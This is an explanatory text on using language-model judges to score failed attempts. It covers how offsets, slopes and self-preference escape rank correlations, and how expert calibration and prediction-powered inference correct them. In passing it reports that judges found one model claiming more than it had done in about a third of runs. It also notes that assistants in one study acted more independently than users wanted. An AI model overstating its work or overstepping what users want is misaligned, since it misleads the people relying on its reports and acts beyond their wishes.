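Averaging scores can produce an excellent ranking of models even when the scores are nearly useless for judging single attempts. For example, a grader might recognise which model wrote each attempt and give it a fixed score matching that model's capability, plus random noise. This grader could not tell a better attempt from a worse one by the same model. But if the fixed scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 25, its single scores correlate with capability at 0.37, and its averages over 100 attempts per model correlate at 0.97.

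Real judges' scores give some information about single attempts. In the single-cell study, Diks and colleagues had four language models score about 1,060 runs against rubrics. Passing runs averaged 75.9 percent and failing runs 58.7 percent. The rank correlation between the score and the pass-or-fail result was 0.30, but even a perfect judge would have reached only 0.56, because about 12 percent of runs passed and a result with two possible values creates many ties. A random passing run outscored a random failing one about 77 percent of the time, but fewer than half of the runs in the top tenth of rubric scores had passed.

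Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a use where scores for single answers matter directly. A developer can generate several answers to the same prompt and show the user only the one a judge scores highest. The study used 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each, all from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores that came with the data.

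The judge's scores correlated with the reference at 0.47 across all answers and at 0.27 within prompts. The correlations differ because some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and the judge was fairly good at distinguishing between them. About three-quarters of the variation in its scores was between prompts. But a developer choosing among four answers to one prompt can only use the differences within that prompt. Picking the answer with the highest score gave 21.0 percent of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have given (95 percent interval 18.9 to 23.3). It picked the best answer 31.6 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent by chance.

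Ties explain some of this. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67 percent of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. When Landesberg had it compare two answers directly, ties became rare and the share of the possible gain it captured rose from 21 to 61 percent. However, some of those pairs were very easy, and direct comparison did worse than separate scores in a stricter test that used four answers and accounted for the computation used. GPT-5.2, a better judge, reached 0.70 within prompts and captured 69 percent of the gain on a smaller sample of 500 prompts.

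The data also included one deliberately bad answer to each prompt, which the main analysis left out. Adding these raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, though the judge was no better at separating the four serious answers. The correlation rose because the bad answers widened the spread in quality, which affects correlations across single answers too.

Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be the right measure for ranking models, so the study isn't evidence against using this check to rank them. But it does mean that an evaluator who plans to pick the best of several failed patches, or to use the scores as a training signal, needs another test. One option is to take failed patches for which the share of tests passed is known, subtract each task's average from both that share and the judge's score, and correlate the differences. The sample would include many attempts per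 model, but the evaluator should still resample whole tasks when calculating the interval, because attempts at the same task are not independent.

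## Offsets that a high rank correlation leaves unseen

A judge can put a pool of models in exactly the right order while scoring all of them far too high. To separate the errors that a rank correlation can miss, suppose that trusted experts also score every failed attempt, on the same scale as the judge. If $Q_m$ is the average of the experts' scores for model $m$, the judge's average is

$$J_m = a + bQ_m + u_m + e_m$$

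The *shared offset*, $a$, is the amount the judge adds for every model. The slope, $b$, is how much the judge's average rises when the experts' average rises by one point. The *model-specific offset*, $u_m$, is how much the judge overmarks or undermarks model $m$ relative to the rest of the pool. The last term, $e_m$, is noise that would change if the evaluator collected new attempts. More attempts shrink the noise but do not change $a$, $b$ or $u_m$.

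Adding 5 to $a$ and subtracting 5 from every $u_m$ leaves the scores unchanged, so by convention the model-specific offsets average zero across the pool. Whether an error counts as shared or model-specific therefore depends on which models the evaluator includes in the pool.

### Why rank correlation ignores the level

Replacing every judge average $J_m$ with $f(J_m)$, where $f$ is any strictly increasing function, changes neither Spearman's ρ nor Kendall's τ. If $J_i < J_j$, then $f(J_i) < f(J_j)$, and tied models stay tied, so every pair of models keeps its order and every model keeps its rank. Spearman's ρ depends only on the ranks, and Kendall's τ depends only on the order of pairs.

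Adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number both preserve rank order. So if the judge has no model-specific offsets and no noise, its averages will correlate with capability exactly as the experts' averages do, for any $a$ and any positive $b$.

The proof applies to the averages, but distorting individual scores can still change the order of the averages. Suppose one model's two failures deserve 0 and 100, and another's both deserve 40, so the correct averages are 50 and 40. A judge that reports ten times the square root of the correct score gives the first model 0 and 100, which still average 50, but gives the second model about 63 both times. The second model then has the higher average, although the judge put all the attempts in the right order. Adding the same number to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, cannot change the order of the averages.

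The table below adds invented expert scores to the six invented models used earlier to explain Spearman's ρ.

| Model | Capability | Judge's mean | Experts' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 128 | 35 | 15 |
| C | 135 | 42 | 22 |
| D | 142 | 50 | 30 |
| E | 150 | 57 | 37 |
| F | 158 | 65 | 45 |

The judge scores every model 20 points too high, so $a = 20$ and $b = 1$. Its average scores still have a rank correlation of 1 with capability, as do the experts'. But if the evaluator requires a mean of at least 50, models D, E and F pass on the judge's scores and none pass on the experts'.

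When the pass mark applies to single attempts, a shared offset changes some models' pass rates more than others', even though it shifts every model's average equally. Suppose each model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. The experts would put 0.4 percent of A's failures and 37 percent of F's at 50 or above, while the judge would put 9 percent and 84 percent there. The same 20-point offset adds 9 percentage points to A's pass rate and 47 to F's, and widens the gap between the two models from about 37 percentage points to 75.

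Rank correlation also doesn't detect a wrong slope. A judge that avoids extreme scores might give each model 40 points plus half of the average score the experts gave it. Its scores would run from 45 to 62.5, and ρ would still be 1, but the gap between A and F would be 17.5 points instead of the 35 the experts found.

### Judges that agree on order but not on level

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides a large example with real judges. Nine models each attempted the opening requests from 178 sessions on K-Dense Web, a commercial research agent for scientists, which gave 1,602 runs. Three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8-Max) opened the files each run produced and scored the run from 0 to 10, where 8 meant that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

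Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.955 for the judges' rankings of the nine models. Grok and Qwen ranked the models in the same order, and the published averages imply that GPT-5.6 Sol's order correlates with theirs at about 0.90.

Their score levels were much further apart, with averages of 5.37 from GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.24 from Grok and 6.38 from Qwen. GPT-5.6 Sol rated 22.2 percent of the runs fully successful, compared with 48.9 percent for Qwen. With Grok or Qwen as the judge, two models averaged above 8. With GPT-5.6 Sol, none did, and the highest average was 7.90. Many readers would first ask whether any of these models does acceptable scientific work, and the answer would depend on which judge was used.

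The judges differed most on the criteria that required scientific knowledge. Two judges' scores for the same run differed by an average of 1.47 points on scientific accuracy and 0.59 on communication. Yet their average rank correlation across runs was 0.76 on both criteria. An evaluator who saw only the correlations would conclude that the judges agreed equally well on both.

A gap in level between judges shows that at least one is wrong, but it doesn't show which, and no human scored any of these runs. GPT-5.6 Sol differs from Grok and Qwen, which agree with each other, but Grok and Qwen could share an offset. If all three judges had scored every run a point lower, every comparison between them would be the same.

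Taking a majority vote doesn't solve this. On 335 runs, two of the three judges rated the work fully successful, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the one that disagreed in 311 of them. The majority verdict on those runs therefore mostly reflects the standard of the two more lenient judges. Brueckner and colleagues treat the order of the models as reproducible, but the level of the scores as dependent on the judges.

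The requests in this study had no verifier, so the judges scored successes and failures together. Nobody compared the scores with an outside measure of capability either, so the study is not a run of the check. All four researchers work for K-Dense, though none of the nine models is the company's own.

Close agreement between judges can also be less impressive than it sounds. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, tested what image generators gain from a *think block*, a passage of text that some of them write before drawing. They replaced that passage with other texts and had judges score the resulting images 0, 1 or 2. Two judges who scored the same 3,110 images were within one point on 96.8 percent of them, and both ranked the texts in the same order.

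On a three-value scale, however, judges differ by more than a point only when one gives 0 and the other gives 2. One judge could score almost every image a point above the other, and the two could still reach 96.8 percent agreement within one point. Xu and colleagues say the judges come from different families, but the two they list are both Qwen models, so they may share some scoring tendencies.

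### Offsets for particular models

A model-specific offset affects a rank correlation only if it is large enough to change the order of the models. In the invented table, F leads E by 8 points. If the judge scored F 7 points too low, F would average 58 and still come first, and ρ would stay at 1.

If the judge undermarked F by 16 points, F would average 49 and drop two places, moving D and E up one place each. The squared rank differences would sum to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/210 = 0.829. An evaluator could report a strong correlation, statistically significant on a one-sided test, even though the judge badly undermarks the best model in the pool.

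In general, if one of $n$ models is $k$ places out of position and the others keep their order, the misplaced model contributes $k^2$ to the sum and the $k$ models it passed contribute 1 each. This gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6k(k+1)}{n(n^2-1)}$$

| Models in the pool | 2 places out | 5 places out | 10 places out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.829 | 0.143 | – |
| 15 | 0.989 | 0.946 | 0.804 |
| 30 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.976 |

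A larger pool gives a more precise correlation but makes an error about any single model harder to see. With fifteen models, one can be five places out of position and ρ will still be 0.946, slightly higher than the 0.94 that Faros reported for six. The evaluator should look at each model's position as well as the coefficient.

Some model-specific offsets raise the correlation, for example when a judge gives stronger models extra credit for polish. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) may contain an example. The study covered assistants that start work without being asked, using 23 combinations of model and agent software in simulated scenarios lasting several days. A judge scored how far a user would trust each assistant. The scores mostly followed how well the assistant did the work. They changed little when it acted more or less independently than the user wanted,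 for example by making a change when the user would have preferred a suggestion.

In a separate study, 30 participants reacted differently from the judge. Their trust fell sharply after one such mismatch, even when the work was correct. If an evaluator tested the judge's trust scores by correlating them with capability, the judge's error would raise the correlation, because the judge would give capable assistants that overstepped more trust than users would.

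The image study by Xu and colleagues measured an offset directly, although it compared texts given to a generator rather than models. On 40 prompts, a judge scored the images 0.38 points higher when the generator was given a description from the benchmark than when it was given its own reasoning. Two human annotators found a difference of 0.03, with a standard error of 0.11. The judge and the annotators ranked the two conditions in the same order, so a rank correlation would have shown them as agreeing.

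This may have happened because the judge was given the benchmark's description when it scored the images. A generator given the same description would be more likely to draw the details the judge checked for. Similarly, a coding judge with access to the official fix might score patches that resemble it too highly.

Another apparent difference in the study largely disappeared with a second judge. For two other image generators, the first judge scored images made from one sentence by an unrelated language model 0.13 and 0.11 points higher than images made from the generator's own plan. The second judge scored the plans almost the same as the first had but the sentence about 0.15 lower, and the advantages fell to 0.00 and 0.05. The researchers then withdrew their claim that the sentence was better. A 0.1-point difference between two models on such a scale would deserve the same caution.

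### Self-preference

Evaluators often use the strongest available model as the judge, and it may also be one of the models they are testing. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own work higher than other judges would. Hiding the model's name doesn't necessarily prevent self-preference, because a judge may still favour writing or reasoning that resembles its own.

Two of the three judges used by Brueckner and colleagues were also among the nine models tested. To measure self-preference, the researchers took the gap between a judge's average score for itself and its average score for the other models, and subtracted the same gap as its peers saw it:

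$$SP = (\text{own score} - \text{score for others}) - (\text{peers' score for it} - \text{peers' score for others})$$

Self-preference is the gap between a judge's scores for itself and for the other models, minus the same gap in its peers' scores. The subtraction removes the effects of the judge's general strictness and of the quality of its work as the other judges see it. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself 7.90 and the other models 5.06, while its peers gave it 8.10 and the others 6.09. Its self-preference was 2.84 − 2.01 = 0.83 points, compared with 0.11 for Grok.

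The next table shows how GPT-5.6 Sol's average for each model differed from that of the other two judges.

| Model scored | GPT-5.6 Sol's mean | Other judges' mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.40 | 8.22 | −1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 8.11 | −0.21 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.15 | 7.68 | −1.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.17 | 7.60 | −0.43 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.15 | 7.36 | −1.21 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.80 | 6.36 | −1.56 |
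| Muse Spark 1.2 | 3.76 | 4.53 | −0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.61 | 3.98 | −0.37 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2.42 | 2.97 | −0.55 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was stricter with some models than with others, as the last column shows. It scored strong models from other developers about 1.5 points lower than the other judges did, but scored itself only 0.2 points lower and GPT-5.6 Luna, also from OpenAI, 0.4 points lower. The differences for the weakest models are small partly because their scores were already near the bottom of the scale. The figure of 0.83 includes those models, so it is probably too low. Relative to Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5 alone, GPT-5.6 Sol favoured itself by about 1.3 points and GPT-5.6 Luna by about 1.1.

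These offsets changed which model came first. When all three judges' scores are averaged, GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 5 by 0.42 points. Without the scores GPT-5.6 Sol gave as a judge, Claude Opus 5 leads by 0.11. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna second, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking of the nine models correlates with theirs at about 0.90.

The pattern doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol was biased. Across the three judges, 32.6 percent of assessments of Claude Opus 5's runs recorded that the model had claimed more than it had done, compared with 6.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol's runs. If GPT-5.6 Sol penalised such claims more heavily than the other two judges, it would also have marked Claude Opus 5 down and itself up. Brueckner and colleagues accept that their design can't distinguish favouritism from a real disagreement about quality.

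An offset that applies to all of a developer's models can distort a comparison between developers while barely affecting ρ. Suppose one company made models A, C and E in the invented table, another made B, D and F, and the judge adds 6 points to the first company's models. Only A and B swap places, so ρ is 0.943, but the second company's average lead shrinks from 7 points to 1. The safest choice for the check is a judge from a developer with no models in the pool. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can at least recompute ρ without the judge's own model family.

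### Judging capability from correct answers

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found a large offset that affected a whole type of model. Its judges read only correct work, whereas the check uses failed attempts. When every strong model solves nearly all of a benchmark's tasks, their scores tie near the top, just as scores on very hard tasks tie at zero. The researchers asked whether the way a model solves easy tasks can predict how well it will do on harder ones.

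The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. For each period, they tried to predict the capability of eight new models, using seven or eight reference models from the previous half-year whose capability they already knew. They called a task *saturated* if the three strongest reference models had all solved it, and sampled up to 100 such tasks in each of four domains (science, maths, coding and cybersecurity). Their prediction methods used only the transcripts of correct solutions to those tasks. They measured the new models' true capability from results on the remaining, harder tasks, using item response theory to express it as an ability score, θ.

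The study compared four methods with a baseline that assigned every new model the average capability of the reference models. One method counted features of the transcripts, such as length and expressions of doubt. Another used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. The third had a judge rate the capability behind each transcript from 1 to 10. The fourth had a judge read two models' correct solutions to the same task and select one as the work of the more capable model. The judge made each comparison twice, once in each order.

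To turn these choices into capability estimates, the researchers first had the judge compare the reference models with one another. This showed how strongly its preferences responded to a known difference in capability. For a new model $m$ and a reference model $r$, the estimate was then

$$\hat{\theta}_m = \theta_r + \frac{\ell_{mr}}{k}$$

where $\ell_{mr}$ is the logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers $m$ to $r$, and $k$ is the slope found among the reference models. The final prediction combined these estimates across reference models and benchmarks, gave more weight to the more precise ones, and moved the result slightly towards the reference models' average.

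Pairwise judging worked best. For 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026, its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 0.86 for counted features, 1.01 for both embeddings and ratings from 1 to 10, and 1.37 for the baseline. It was also the only method that reliably beat the baseline once the researchers allowed for each method's uncertainty. Within individual domains, it did so only in coding and cybersecurity.

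Pairwise judging failed badly on maths in early 2025, when the first reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, entered the study. One period earlier, it had predicted maths capability with an error of only 0.11, against 0.53 for the baseline. In early 2025 its error was 0.24 for the three new models that didn't reason this way and 6.20 for the five that did. It underestimated all five by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On a typical scale for θ, a model with an even chance of solving a task would have about an 8 percent chance if its ability were 2.5 units lower.

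The formula helps explain why calibration didn't prevent this. If the judge undervalues a new type of model, the log-odds contain an extra negative term, and the estimate is too low by the size of that term divided by $k$. Calibrating on the reference models can correct the judge's slope, but it can't remove this offset because none of those models has it.

Long reasoning doesn't fully explain the judge's error on the five models. With the reasoning hidden, their error fell from 6.20 to 3.37, still far above the 0.24 for the others. With only five models, the fall could be due to chance.

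Averaging three judges' predictions lowered the error across all eight early-2025 models from 3.97 to 2.75, compared with 3.41 for the baseline. More data didn't reliably reduce the error. In maths in early 2026, the error grew as the judge compared more transcripts, which suggests that extra comparisons sometimes reinforced a consistent bias. Self-preference had little effect in this study, since removing the comparisons in which a judge assessed its own work didn't change the results for the 16 later models.

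The study reports squared errors and likelihood ratios, not rank correlations, but errors this large probably changed the order of the models. In its separate estimates from all the maths tasks, the strongest reasoning model of early 2025 was 1.9 units above the weakest of the three other models. Lowering every reasoning model by at least 2.1 units would therefore put all five reasoning models below the other three. If the order within each group stayed the same, ρ would be −0.43.

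A mixed pool would therefore have exposed the problem. A pool of only earlier models could not have, because none of them had the offset. A pool of only reasoning models would also have hidden it if the judge had undermarked them all by about the same amount. When a new type of model appears, evaluators should repeat the check with both old and new types in the pool.

### What carries over to failed attempts

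*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* supports one premise of the check, that work with the same verdict can still contain information about the model that produced it.

This result doesn't show that a judge can recognise partial progress, because every solution was complete. The judge also had to guess which model was more capable rather than assess the work, so it could use any clue, including style. Relying on such clues is a fault in a judge that is supposed to assess the work.

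In one of the study's examples, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-20b both answered a physics question correctly, and the judge preferred GLM-5.2's answer because it proved a fact that gpt-oss-20b had only recalled. GLM-5.2 was the much stronger model, but its proof contained a mistake about the sum of two squares, which the judge missed in both presentation orders. The judge picked the stronger model because it had written a proof, whether or not the proof was sound. On failed attempts, where mistakes matter most, a judge that worked like this could rank models well and still give poor grades.

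Some of the study's success may also have come from differences in which tasks each model had solved. Under the main rule, the judge compared two models only on tasks both had solved, so the tasks could differ from pair to pair. Pairwise judging then had 19 percent of the baseline's error. When the researchers kept only tasks that every model in the period had solved, this rose to 49 percent, and in science the method did slightly worse than the baseline. The stricter rule also changed the set of harder tasks that defined capability, so it doesn't isolate the effect of task selection. The result is still a reason to compare failed attempts on the same tasks.

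The offset for reasoning models is the result most likely to carry over. Their working looks different from that of older models whether or not the answer is right, so a judge unfamiliar with it could misread both correct and failed attempts. But the direction of the offset could differ, because a judge might undervalue long working that leads to a correct answer and overvalue similar working that leads to a wrong one.

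### When an offset matters

The difference between the judge's averages for two models is

$$J_i - J_j = b(Q_i - Q_j) + (u_i - u_j) + (e_i - e_j)$$

The shared offset cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's, so it is harmless if an evaluator only wants to know which model's failures are better. A positive slope preserves the order but changes how large the difference looks. Model-specific offsets don't cancel, and they matter most between models of similar quality, where $Q_i - Q_j$ is small.

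A threshold depends on every term. Leaving out noise, the judge's average for a model reaches a threshold $T$ exactly when

$$Q_m \ge \frac{T - a - u_m}{b}$$

If $a = 20$, $b = 1$ and there is no model-specific offset, a score of 50 from the judge corresponds to a score of 30 from the experts. To apply the experts' threshold of 50, an evaluator would have to set the judge's threshold at 70. Calculating that threshold requires an estimate of $a$ from attempts that both the judge and experts have graded.

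A shared offset leaves trends intact only if it stays constant. If an evaluator had scored the runs collected by Brueckner and colleagues with GPT-5.6 Sol and then switched to Qwen3.8-Max, the average would have risen by 1.0 point with no change in the work. That is nearly the gap between the first and fifth models in the combined ranking. When switching judges, the evaluator should have the new judge rescore the old attempts.

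Keeping the same judge doesn't remove the problem if the models change. Suppose experts give four successive generations of models average scores of 20, 25, 30 and 35 points for their failed attempts. A judge scores the first two generations 20 points too high and the last two, which are reasoning models, only 12 points too high, so its averages are 40, 45, 42 and 47. The experts' scores rise by 5 points per generation, but the judge's scores fall by 3 points at the third generation, and the fourth ends only 2 points above the second. Even so, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the true order is 0.8.

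*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* also found that predictions got worse as the time between the reference models and the new ones increased. For science, it predicted the capability of models from early 2026 with an error of 0.25 when the reference models and the judge came from late 2025. The error was 0.47 when they came from early 2025 and 10.39 when they came from 2023. The errors also grew when it predicted the capability of older models from newer ones. A high correlation on one generation of models is therefore weak evidence about the judge's scores for another, even if the newer models are no harder to grade.

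## Measuring and correcting the judge's error of level

To measure how far a judge's scores are from the right level, an evaluator needs experts to grade some of the same failed attempts. This *calibration sample* should be a random draw from each model's failures. The experts should use the judge's rubric and scale, without seeing its scores or the models' names. At least two experts should grade some of the same attempts, because agreement with an expert means little if the experts don't agree with each other.

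### Mean difference and limits of agreement

For each graded attempt, the evaluator subtracts the experts' score from the judge's. The average of these differences, $\bar{d}$, is the simplest estimate of the shared offset. The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman, who worked on comparing medical measurements, added a range called the *limits of agreement*:

$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96\,s_d$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of them fall within the limits. Suppose a judge scores attempts 20 points too high on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 15. The limits are then −9 and 49. Subtracting 20 from every score corrects the average, but the corrected score of a single attempt could still be 29 points too high or too low.

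Bland and Altman also recommended plotting each difference against the average of the two scores, to see whether the error changes with the quality of the work. Plotting the difference against the judge's score alone would be misleading. An attempt that the judge happened to overmark has both a high score and a large difference, so random error would produce an upward trend by itself.

### Slope and concordance

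Regressing the judge's scores on the experts' scores estimates both the shared offset and the slope. The earlier invented judge, which gave each model 40 points plus half of the experts' average, has an intercept of 40 and a slope of 0.5. Its scores for the six invented models average 26.75 points above the experts', but they are 35 points too high for A and only 17.5 too high for F. Subtracting 26.75 from each of the judge's averages would leave A about 8 points too high and F about 9 too low. Subtracting 40 and dividing by 0.5 would correct both, but it would also double any random error in the averages.

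Random error in the experts' scores makes the slope look too flat. If such error accounts for 20 percent of the variation in their scores, a true slope of 1 will appear as 0.8. The intercept will then look too high, and if the experts' average score is 26.5, a true offset of 20 points will appear as about 25. Averaging two experts' grades for each attempt would raise the apparent slope to 0.89.

Lin's concordance coefficient combines errors of order and level in one number:

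$$\rho_c = \frac{2s_{JQ}}{s_J^2 + s_Q^2 + (\bar{J}-\bar{Q})^2}$$

Here $\bar{J}$ and $\bar{Q}$ are the averages of the judge's and experts' scores, $s_J^2$ and $s_Q^2$ are their variances, and $s_{JQ}$ is their covariance. The coefficient is 1 only if every pair of scores is identical. In the six-model table where the judge scored every model 20 points too high, both variances and the covariance are 148.25 (dividing by six), so

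$$\rho_c = \frac{296.5}{296.5 + 400} = 0.43$$

Spearman's ρ for the same scores is 1, so it misses the offset that concordance detects. But a concordance of 0.43 doesn't show whether the problem is an offset, a wrong slope or noise. Concordance also depends on how far apart the models are. If the six models were half as far apart, the same 20-point offset would give 0.16. The mean difference and slope are more useful because an evaluator can use them to correct the scores.

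### How many attempts to grade

For $n$ graded attempts, the 95 percent margin of error for the mean difference is about $1.96\,s_d/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences, here an invented value of 15.

| Aim | Attempts to grade |
|---|---|
| Shared offset to within about ±4 points | 50 |
| Each model's offset to within ±5 points | 35 per model |
| The difference between two models' offsets to within ±5 points | 70 per model |

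Fifty attempts are manageable for most evaluators. Measuring every model separately takes 210 attempts for a pool of six and 525 for fifteen. The last row requires twice as many per model because the difference between two offsets includes the errors in both.

The figures in the table apply to independent attempts. If the 50 attempts are five at each of ten tasks, the judge might tend to overmark all five attempts at the same task. If the errors on two attempts at one task correlate at 0.2, the 50 attempts give only as much information as about 28 independent ones, and the margin grows from ±4.2 to ±5.6 points. Grading one attempt at each of 50 tasks is usually better.

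The limits of agreement are less certain than the mean. With 50 attempts, each limit has a margin of about ±7 points. The evaluator can roughly estimate the standard deviation from a pilot sample of 20 attempts and use it to plan the rest of the grading.

### Testing for model-specific offsets

To see whether the judge treats models differently, the evaluator can average the differences for each model and check whether these averages vary more than chance would explain. One way is to shuffle the model names among graded attempts at the same task several thousand times and count how often the shuffled averages spread as widely as the real ones. A single test for the whole pool is better than one test per model, because with fifteen models and no real offsets, separate tests at the 0.05 level would have about an even chance of flagging at least one.

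The evaluator should also check whether the offsets rise with capability, because that would inflate the rank correlation. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a check in *CESBench*, on 11 models that answered questions about the security of cryptographic devices. The judge, Qwen3.5-397B, marked justified verdicts on whether a security claim was true and diagnoses of engineering problems. One of the researchers re-marked 77 verdicts and 174 diagnoses without seeing the judge's scores or the models' names.

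The judge scored 2.3 points lower than the researcher on the security claims and 3.6 points higher on the diagnoses, though only the second difference was statistically significant. If both differences are real, correcting the diagnosis scores with an offset measured on the claims would make them less accurate. An evaluator should therefore calibrate the judge separately for each type of task.

The differences showed no clear trend with the models' scores (Spearman's ρ of −0.28 for the claims and −0.08 for the diagnoses). This is reassuring but weak evidence, because with 11 models a rough 95 percent interval around −0.28 runs from −0.75 to 0.38. The researcher re-marked an average of only 7 claims and 16 diagnoses per model. If the differences had a standard deviation of 15, each model's average difference would be uncertain by about 11 points for claims and 7 for diagnoses. A trend test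 could also miss a bias towards one developer's models if those models ranged from weak to strong. Because one person did all the re-marking, the 3.6 points could partly reflect that person's strictness.

### Correcting pass-or-fail verdicts

For a judge that only passes or fails attempts, two error rates are enough to correct a solve rate. Let $t$ be the share of true successes that the judge accepts (its *sensitivity*) and $f$ its false-pass rate, which is one minus its *specificity*. If the true solve rate is $p$, the judge reports

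$$R = tp + f(1-p)$$

as explained earlier. Subtracting $f$ from both sides gives $R - f = p(t-f)$, so

$$p = \frac{R-f}{t-f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If a judge accepts 90 percent of successes, 20 percent of failures, and 41 percent of all attempts, the true solve rate is (0.41 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 30 percent.

A calibration sample of failures gives only $f$, so the evaluator must also grade some successes to find $t$. The corrected solve rate can be imprecise even with a good sample. In this example, 50 graded failures would determine $f$ only to within about 11 percentage points, which alone makes the corrected rate uncertain by about as much.

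The formula also handles an error that subtracting an average offset would not. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, define the judge's bias for a model as its reported solve rate minus the true one, which in this notation is

$$f(1-p) - (1-t)p$$

The first term counts false passes and the second counts missed successes. If $t$ is 90 percent and $f$ is 10 percent for every model, the judge overstates the solve rate by 6 points for a model that solves 20 percent of tasks and understates it by 6 points for one that solves 80 percent. The average bias across these two models is zero, so subtracting it would change nothing, whereas the formula recovers both solve rates exactly.

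### Error rates that vary by model

A pooled correction uses the same $t$ and $f$ for every model, and can make comparisons worse when the real rates differ between models. The hypothetical judge described earlier accepted every success, 30 percent of the stronger model's failures, and 10 percent of the weaker model's failures. A calibration sample with equal numbers of failures from each model would give a pooled false-pass rate of 20 percent.

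| | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True solve rate | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Judge's report | 58% | 28% | 30 points |
| After the pooled correction | 47.5% | 10% | 37.5 points |
| After correcting each model separately | 40% | 20% | 20 points |

The pooled correction brings the average of the two solve rates to 28.75 percent, close to the true 30 percent, but makes the gap between them nearly twice the true gap. Dividing by $t-f$, which is 0.8 here, enlarges every difference between models, including the part caused by the judge's errors.

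A judge's error rate can depend on which model it is grading, even when the judge is usually right. In one test by Dorner and colleagues, the judge answered multiple-choice questions itself and marked a model correct when their answers matched. A better model correctly answers some questions that the judge gets wrong, and the judge then marks it wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that if every question has two possible answers, and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does and some that it doesn't, the judge will rank the models in exactly the reverse order. Real models didn't fit this pattern perfectly, but Llama 3 70B, a judge with 79 percent accuracy, still ranked ten leading models badly out of order.

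A judge that agrees with the true verdicts 90 percent of the time can still overstate one model's solve rate by 10 points and understate another's by 10. Without more information about its errors, we can trust its verdicts to rank two models only if their true solve rates are more than 20 points apart.

### Combining a few expert grades with many judge scores

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the judge's scores on a large set of attempts and corrects them with expert grades on a small one. If the judge alone scores $N$ attempts by a model, and both the judge and the experts score another $n$, the estimate of the experts' average is

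$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(Q_k-J_k)$$

Suppose the judge gives 1,000 of a model's failures an average score of 50, and experts score another 50 failures an average of 20 points lower than the judge does. The corrected estimate of the model's average is 30. If the judge's and experts' scores each have a standard deviation of 25, and the differences between them have a standard deviation of 15, the 95 percent margin of error is ±4.4 points. With the 50 expert grades alone, the margin would be ±6.9 points, and experts would have to grade about 122 failures to reach ±4.4 without the judge.

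The method is unbiased if the attempts graded by experts are a random sample, even if the judge is bad. However, the correction adds noise if the judge's scores correlate only weakly with the experts'. A weighted version reduces the judge's influence in that case, and with the best weight it is never less precise than the expert grades alone.

Using judge scores can reduce the number of expert grades needed for a given precision by a factor of at most $1/(1-r^2)$, where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's and experts' scores across one model's attempts. Even with unlimited judge scores, this factor is at most 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5, about 2 for 0.7 and 5.3 for 0.9. The correlation between mean failure scores and capability can't replace $r$, because it compares models rather than single attempts.

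Dorner and colleagues prove a stricter limit for pass-or-fail verdicts. If the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds, then $r^2$ is at most 0.5. An unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can then at most double the effective number of expert verdicts. For example, if a model solves 80 percent of its tasks and the judge is right 80 percent of the time, 100 expert verdicts combined with the judge's give an estimate no more precise than 200 expert verdicts alone would, however many attempts the judge marks.

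On hard tasks, the condition often doesn't hold, because almost any judge agrees with the verifier more often than the models succeed. Even then, the judge can save few expert verdicts. If a model solves 20 percent of its tasks, and the judge accepts 70 percent of its successes and 10 percent of its failures, the judge agrees with the verifier on 86 percent of attempts. But combining the judge's scores with 100 expert verdicts gives at most the precision of about 150 expert verdicts alone.

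In the paper's experiments on a general-knowledge test and a chat benchmark, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts helped, but the gain stayed below two for the strongest models. The judges were from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better, although the theorem applies to any judge that meets its conditions. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could raise the gain to as much as a factor of four, so the method is most promising where checking work is much easier than doing it.

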